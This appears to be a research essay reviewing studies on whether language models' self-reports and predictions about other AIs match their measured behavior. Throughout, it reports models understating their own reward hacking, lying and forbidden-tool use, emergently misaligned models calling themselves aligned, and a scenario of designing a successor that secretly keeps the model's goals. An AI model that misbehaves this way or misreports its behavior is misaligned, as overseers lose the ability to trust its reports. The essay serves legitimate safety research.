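The gap could also arise because models tend to answer questions about "you" by stating a policy, and questions about a typical assistant by estimating how often something happens. Similarly, a manager asked whether the company pays its invoices late might say "no, we pay within 30 days", but estimate that a typical company pays one invoice in five late. The manager needn't be hiding anything, since the first answer describes the company's rule rather than how often the company follows it.

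Blandfort and Pawar's wording experiment supports this explanation. The table shows what share of the answers from a description were exactly 0.

| | Final question about "you" | Final question about a typical capable AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description about "you" | 72% | 49% |
| Description about an AI assistant | 75% | 54% |

Changing the subject of the final question from "you" to another AI reduced the share of zeros by 21 to 23 points, while rewriting the description increased it by only 3 to 5 points. Models therefore give many more zeros when asked what "you" would do, even when the description is entirely about another AI assistant.

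Models showed the same pattern when they were given the test items. In 27% of the paired answers to each item, the model answered exactly 0 about itself and gave a higher number for AI in general. The reverse happened in 3%. The models' reasoning also differed between the two questions. One model answered "I would not" about itself, but wrote that a typical assistant trained on human feedback "will heavily weight the user's confidence" and predicted a 100% chance that such an assistant would give in. When models gave a graded answer about themselves, they sometimes reasoned about a population instead, as in "some instances of the AI would succumb".

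People's predictions about themselves, like a policy, don't change much with the situation. Dunning describes a study in which students predicted whether they would help pick up spilled jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% alone to 50% in a group. The actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. Dunning attributes this to people predicting their own behavior from their intentions and other people's behavior from the pressures those people face.

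Policy answers, which describe how a model is meant to behave, could also explain why models that behave differently describe themselves alike. In Contreras's questionnaire, all 25 models rated a deferential description of themselves near the bottom of the scale, with scores from 1.01 to 1.98. If developers generally train assistants not to be deferential, every model's answer can accurately describe that aim, no matter how often the model is deferential.

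The number of agents in the question might matter too. *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (Critcher and Dunning, 2013) asked 91 Yale students about academic honesty. The students gave a randomly selected student a 62% chance of having been honest, but thought that only 48% of all students had been. People may therefore judge an individual more kindly than a group, even when the individual is someone else. This probably doesn't explain the models' zeros, because the share of zeros was 49% whether the question was about "a typical capable AI assistant" or 100 AI agents.

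It isn't clear how much of the 15-point gap comes from policy answers. If most of it did, telling models not to answer in absolutes should help. One of the study's prompts asked how often the model would put one value above another, and told it to answer exactly 0 or 100 only if it was certain. These answers were still too low by 16 points on average, compared with 19 for ordinary self-reports. The prompt also differed in other ways, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the understatement isn't just a habit of answering 0.

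The lying test supports the same conclusion. When models could see the test items, they overestimated their own lying by 15 points, so they were not consistently stating a policy of honesty. They still rated AI in general 13 points worse than themselves. Policy answers and desirability bias probably both contribute, and they are hard to separate because the policies that developers train into models are mostly flattering.

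### Why clearer questions deepened the denial

When Blandfort and Pawar explained to models how the behavior was measured, without showing them test items, self-reports did not become more accurate overall, and some models flatly denied the behavior. For reward hacking, the explanation made clear that the behavior meant choosing a wrong answer to get more points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction then fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick, which had given 14 different values across the conditions, now gave only two.

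Five of the six models still answered exactly 0 for every condition on forbidden tools, even though the explanation described how the pressure on the model would increase. The explanation improved predictions only for knowledge, where the models had no bad behavior to deny.

The researchers think that models present a more idealized picture of themselves when a question makes the wrongdoing more obvious. Going for the most points on an exam may sound sensible until someone describes it as knowingly picking a wrong answer. A model could also sincerely reason that it would never do something so plainly wrong. In either case, the clearer question moves the answer away from the measured behavior. The slang prompt may have worked on Llama 4 Maverick because it instead made the behavior sound normal.

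Models also seem to idealize other AIs when the wrongdoing is obvious. On reward hacking, their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high when they were given a description. When they were given the items and an explanation of the measurement, those answers were 16 points too low. Answers about "you" fell less, from 2 points too low to 21 points too low. The items themselves may have caused part of both drops.

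This may help explain why asking about another AI doesn't always prevent denial. Blandfort and Pawar report that anonymity and some third-person wordings did not reduce denial at all. When asked about forbidden tools, the six smaller models gave the same denial about every named model but varied answers about capable AI agents in general. One possible reason is that a model can answer a question about a named assistant, like one about "you", by stating what that assistant should do, whereas a question about 100 agents calls for a count.

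The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the results, because Claude Sonnet 4 gave varied answers about the same named models. It matters for questions about "a similar AI" because models could answer them as they would questions about a named assistant or about AI in general. A researcher who gets a 0 can't assume that the third-person wording removed the denial.

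### Less bias, but no smaller error

Errors in opposite directions cancel in signed bias but not in *mean absolute error*, which averages the sizes of the errors: $\frac{1}{C}\sum_i|\hat{y}_i-y_i|$. Suppose a model predicts 50% for both law and physics, and the measured rates are 20% and 80%. The signed bias is zero, but the mean absolute error is 30 points.

The next table shows both measures, in percentage points, averaged over all nine tests.

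| Prediction | Signed bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| From a description, about "you" | −19 | 25 |
| From a description, about AI in general | −7 | 27 |
| With test items, about "you" | −9 | 23 |
| With test items, about AI in general | −2 | 24 |
| With test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | −8 | 22 |
| Cross-model mean | −1 | 18 |

Asking about AI in general from a description removed 12 points of bias, but the typical error was no smaller. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the typical errors of 25 and 27 may not really differ. The generic answers were wrong in both directions, while the self-reports were mostly too low. Averaging the two answers still left a bias of −15 points on the development conditions, compared with −21 for self-reports and −9 for generic answers.

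When developers have to ask a model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing it the test items and asking about AI in general, which they call the best-calibrated form of question they found. It had the smallest signed bias, at only −2 points. But asking the same question about "you" gave a slightly lower absolute error, and so did averaging other models' answers about themselves.

The recommendation therefore suits someone who wants an average across many behaviors, such as a rough estimate of how often AI agents misbehave overall. It is weaker for a decision about one behavior. A company that asked the generic question from a description would overestimate reward hacking by 31 points and might delay a model or add safeguards without good reason. The generic question also doesn't reliably prevent false reassurance, which many companies would consider the worse mistake. On forbidden tools,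 it reduced the understatement only from 42 points to 35.

Blandfort and Pawar's other suggestion, to use measurements of a similar model's behavior, has better support. The cross-model mean had the smallest absolute error in the table, and nothing guarantees that this error will be low. Its low signed bias is weaker evidence, because the signed errors again nearly cancel when averaged over all the models. The cross-model mean draws on many models, so a company that has measured only one similar model can't count on the same accuracy.

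## What happens to the answers when a model is retrained?

When two models give different answers about "a similar AI", they may differ in how they behave, in what they have learned about AI, or in both. Retraining a single model can separate these explanations. When a developer trains Llama-3.3-70B to give in to pushback more often, its estimate of how often a similar AI gives in should rise if it is really reporting its own behavior, but not if it is expressing a general belief about AI. Comparing answers before and after retraining also removes any constant bias, since a model that always underestimates the rate by ten points will still get the change right.

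This test requires that a model's self-descriptions keep up with its new behavior and that its beliefs about other AIs stay the same. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether the first condition holds, but very little on the second.

### Can a retrained model describe its new behavior?

Binder and colleagues found that when a model's behavior changes, its predictions of its single outputs partly change to match. Betley and colleagues (2025) tested models' descriptions of their broader tendencies. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write code with security flaws could state "The code I write is insecure".

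*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three of the same setups with open models. One model learned to prefer a risky large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. Another learned to write insecure code. A third learned a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word. The researchers then asked about these behaviors, for example whether the model writes secure or insecure code. The table shows how often the answers described the new behavior correctly.

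| Learned behavior | Training the whole network | Smallest change to one layer | One fixed pattern, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky rewards | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The last column shows results for the original model with the same pattern added to its internal activity, whatever the input. Adding the pattern worked about as well as retraining. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites an earlier result of this kind as a sign that an introspective mechanism is involved.

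But a simpler explanation is a constant push toward "risk", which would make a model choose risky rewards and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if it had no information about its own choices. The push seems specific to a topic, since patterns learned from risky choices produced correct answers about insecure code only about 20% of the time. Still, a push toward risk might also make the model describe a friend, a bank or another AI as risk-seeking. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about "you", so they can't show whether this happens.

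*Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes another result that is harder to explain this way. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each attribute of an option. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. They couldn't have learned random weights from training text about AI, and a push toward a single word probably can't explain the reports either. Some self-descriptions therefore do change with retraining, and an answer about "a similar AI" could be a disguised self-report about a newly trained tendency.

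### Models made harmful and then repaired

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked how models described themselves across two rounds of training. They used *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers or secure code.

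At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They collected ten responses to each prompt and scored the most harmful one. They also had the models describe themselves in four formats. In one, the model chose between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful". In another, the researchers told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then noted which language it used.

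All scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any training, the models averaged 0.07 for behavior and close to zero for self-description.

| Training data | Measure | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Behavior | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-description | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Behavior | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-description | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Self-descriptions moved in the same direction as behavior both times, and the rank correlation between the two across all 15 model versions was 0.79. But repairing the trivia models improved their self-descriptions much more than their behavior. The full-size model largely recovered, with its harmfulness falling from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest model's fell only from 0.73 to 0.60. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-descriptions would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

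The self-descriptions may also have changed without the models having any information about themselves. A model that has learned to give bad answers might call itself harmful because that is the bad answer to the question. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have taught the models to describe themselves this way. Asking the models whether a typical AI system is harmless or harmful would help check this. If those answers shifted just as much, the change would not be specific to how the models describe themselves. The self-assessment questions in this study were all about the model itself.

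### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Self-descriptions sometimes follow behavior less closely than this. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful examples. They then showed descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI to each fine-tuned model and asked which one it resembled.

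| Training data | Prompts with at least one harmful response in ten | AI the model said it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | The misaligned one, 96–100% of the time |
| Insecure code | 65% | The aligned one, every time |
| Bad security advice | 97% | The aligned one, every time |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | The aligned one, every time |

The models in the last three rows did shift somewhat on other self-assessment questions, scoring 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their answers contradicted their behavior most clearly when they had to choose between two options. For example, the insecure-code model was shown a harmless response and a harmful one, one of which was its own, and asked which it would be more likely to write. It chose its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless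 but only 14% of the time when it was harmful, so it almost always picked the harmless one.

Researchers have to check separately that retraining has changed a model's view of itself before they draw conclusions from an unchanged answer about "a similar AI".

Weckauff and colleagues also had each fine-tuned model rate how harmful the other models' responses were. All six models rated harmless responses too harshly and harmful ones too leniently, whether they described themselves as aligned or misaligned. The model trained on financial advice had the largest error and also the self-description that best matched its behavior. This is one of the few results about how retraining affects a model's judgments of other AIs, but it has limited relevance to third-person questions. Rating a finished response is different from estimating how often another AI would give one, and a tendency to choose scores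 near the middle of the scale would produce the same errors.

### Predicting one output and knowing a rate

A model that can label itself risk-seeking may still be unable to report accurately how often it takes risks. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether training can give models this ability. They first fine-tuned models on 30,000 questions about single outputs, following the method of Binder and colleagues.

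The next table shows the results on new categories of prompts and two measures of whether the models had learned about their tendencies. Both measures are correlations between measured rates and self-reports. For the first, the models reported from a description of the situation, and for the second, they could see the test items.

| Model | Single outputs predicted correctly | Self-report from a description | Self-report with test items |
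|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

All four models became much better at predicting single outputs, a task on which always guessing the most common answer would score between 38% and 43%. Their reports of their own tendencies hardly changed.

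This fits the obstacle described earlier, that a model can simulate its reply to one prompt but has no similarly direct way to work out how often it gives a certain kind of reply across many prompts. Similarly, a person can tell whether they find a joke funny without knowing what share of all jokes they laugh at.

The obstacle explains the column for descriptions better than the one for test items. With test items, the model predicts one item at a time and the researchers average the predictions, so we might expect practice at predicting single outputs to help. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models already use the information they get from processing an item, and that the remaining difficulty is that their behavior varies between attempts. Practice at naming the second word of a response may also not carry over to questions about caving. The researchers propose a test in which the model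 first writes its answer to the item and then turns that answer into a prediction. If accuracy rises, models can simulate themselves on these items but don't do so unless prompted.

### When training moves the behavior it describes

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on the models' own rates. They used yes/no questions in 151 categories, written by language models for Anthropic. For each category, they measured how much more often a model affirms a behavior when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". If a model affirms a liking for risk 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, its *acquiescence gap* is 30 points. These gaps barely correlate between models, so a general belief about AI helps little in predicting them.

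In training, each model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate of "yes" answers. But training also changed how the models answered the questions, so the rates they learned were partly out of date by the end. The researchers call this *behavioral drift*.

The table gives the correlations for 40 categories that the researchers kept out of training. The column names follow the paper's definitions.

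| Model | Before: fit to own behavior | After: fit to own behavior | After: fit to behavior before training | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

According to the paper's text, the retrained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but in the table, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better than its old behavior. The labels of the two "after" columns may be swapped. Either way, one of the four models describes its old behavior clearly better than its new behavior. That model is Qwen if the labels are right and Llama if they are swapped. The two columns differ most for the models that drifted most, and are almost the same for Gemma and DeepSeek, which barely drifted.

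Training on rates also seemed to improve self-reports on the demographic bias test, which was not part of the training. Gemma's correlation on that test rose by 0.41. However, the training also made Gemma behave more like other models, so a general belief about AI would describe Gemma better than before even if Gemma had learned nothing about itself.

To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar checked how much better the cross-model mean predicted each model after training. For Gemma, the mean's predictions improved by 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.29 in self-reports that typicality doesn't explain. For Llama, self-reports improved by 0.22 and the mean's predictions by 0.13, which leaves 0.09. For a Llama model trained on single outputs, the remaining gain was essentially zero.

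The remaining gain from training on rates was positive for all four models, but only Gemma's is convincing. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers exclude Llama and Qwen from this test because their measured behavior was too noisy. DeepSeek's self-reports improved by just 0.04, and most of its remaining gain came from the model becoming less typical. Gemma's improvement didn't extend to pushback, where the correlation between its self-reports and behavior fell from −0.11 to −0.34.

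In another version of the training, the researchers asked the model how many more or fewer times it would answer "yes" than a typical language model would. This version comes closest to teaching a model how it differs from AI in general. The retrained Llama and DeepSeek became much better at predicting their own acquiescence gaps, but on demographic bias only Gemma had a large remaining gain, of 0.40. Blandfort and Pawar don't report asking any of the retrained models about a similar AI or AI in general, so we don't know whether those answers changed too.

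### Text about AI can change behavior

In the studies so far, researchers changed what models did and then looked at what the models said about themselves. The text about AI that models read in training can also influence their answers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch on mostly the same data but with different amounts and kinds of text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly keeps the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

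| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Those about aligned AIs had a large effect, even on scenarios that none of them covered, while those about misaligned AIs had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they covered. The researchers then trained all four models further as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs still chose the misaligned action much less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9% against 34%). The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs now also chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary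 text.

In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues got a similar result for reward hacking. They trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack but don't demonstrate it, and this training could either increase or decrease the behavior.

These results make it more plausible that training on documents about AI assistants could change both a model's behavior and its general beliefs about AI. Its answers would then match its behavior without any introspection. To test for disguised self-report, researchers should therefore change a model's behavior by training it on examples of that behavior, not on text about AI.

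The experiment by Tice and colleagues also shows how hard it can be to separate behavior from belief. The researchers told their models that they were an AI assistant, then had them choose between two written actions. They describe the scenarios as measuring how a model predicts such an assistant will behave, which is close to a third-person question. More realistic tasks would better show whether the documents changed what the models do as well as what they predict an AI will do.

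### Does training on examples stay with the self?

Examples of behavior might also change what a model believes about others. The best evidence comes from questions about people. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one belief about oneself, for example that one is incapable. The models then chose among six replies in other situations. On kinds of questions that the training had not included, they chose replies that fit the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

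The training also changed behavior. On factual questions that both groups could answer, models trained on the belief that they are incapable responded "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the belief that they are capable.

For three of the models, the researchers also asked about other people. Some versions learned the reactions as their own replies, and others learned them as the thoughts of a person called Sam. The researchers then asked about the model itself, Sam, or Jordan, who never appeared in the training. Judgments about all three changed by similar amounts. The changes differed by at most 2.4 points for any one way of presenting the reactions, while training on a model's own replies shifted its choices by about 20 points in total. Models trained on their own replies changed their judgments about themselves slightly more, and those trained on Sam's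 thoughts changed their judgments about Sam slightly more.

In *spillover*, training a model on one subject changes its answers about others. If spillover works the same way for AIs, training a model to give in more often would raise its estimates for itself, a similar AI and AI in general by nearly the same amount. A researcher who asked only about a similar AI would see the answer change with the model's behavior and could mistake it for a disguised self-report.

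We can't be sure it works the same way. In the training and the main tests, Wu and colleagues told the models that they were an ordinary person talking with a counselor. The model's "self" was therefore a person, like Sam and Jordan, which may have made it natural to treat them alike. When the researchers used a standard assistant prompt or no such instruction, the effect of the training fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. An AI assistant might also have more reason for distinguishing itself from AI in general than one ordinary person has for distinguishing themselves from another.

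### A constructed before-and-after test

Researchers would have to ask the model about several subjects before and after retraining to tell spillover from disguised self-report. Suppose they train a model on conversations in which an assistant gives in to pushback, and get the following invented results.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate of giving in | 20% | 60% | +40 |
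| Answer about a similar AI | 25% | 50% | +25 |
| Answer about AI in general | 30% | 32% | +2 |
| Answer about humans | 35% | 35% | 0 |

The model's answer about humans didn't change, which shows that it hasn't just started to give higher numbers or to think that everyone gives in more. Its answer about AI in general shows that its belief about AI in general has hardly changed either. If its answer about a similar AI came only from that belief, that answer should have risen by about 2 points, but it rose by 25.

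We can use these changes to estimate w, the weight on the self in the weighted-answer model. Any constant bias cancels out, which leaves

$$\Delta a = w\,\Delta s + (1-w)\,\Delta g$$

where Δ means the change from before to after. If the model's estimate of itself rose by the full 40 points, then 25 = 40w + 2(1 − w), and w is about 0.61. If the model noticed only part of the change and its self-estimate rose by 25 points, w would be 1. The researchers can't settle this just by asking the model about itself, because it might answer 0 both times.

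A weight of 0.61 would be good evidence that the answer draws on the model's own behavior, but not that the model is indirectly describing itself. The model could sincerely expect a similar AI to behave as it does. The researchers could test this by asking the model about an AI that resembled it before the retraining but was not retrained itself. The answer should return to about 25% if it is a sincere prediction and stay near 50% if it is an indirect self-description.

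Spillover could produce the same table if it is weaker for subjects that are less like the assistant in the training conversations. A similar AI is most like that assistant, followed by AI in general and then humans. The model might have learned from the conversations that assistants of this kind give in, and be reporting that. Or the training might have made it more likely to answer "gives in", especially on questions that resemble the training data. In both cases, the model would be answering without using information about its own tendencies.

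To test for this, the researchers could show the training conversations to a copy of the original model as a record of some other assistant, without training the copy on them. If the copy also raises its answer about a similar AI to 50%, the conversations alone are enough to explain the result. The researchers could also train a copy on the same conversations, but labeled as the work of another AI. If that copy still gives in only 20% of the time but answers 50%, its belief has changed but its behavior has not. This may be difficult to achieve, since in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, models that learned Sam's thoughts also changed their answers about themselves a good deal. A further copy, trained on neutral conversations, would show how much the answers change after any retraining.

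No one seems to have run this test for questions about AI. Wu and colleagues came closest, but with people as the subjects. Vaugrante and colleagues measured models' behavior and self-descriptions before and after each round of training. Repeating their experiment with added questions at each stage about a similar AI, AI in general and humans could show whether the changes are specific to how a model describes itself.
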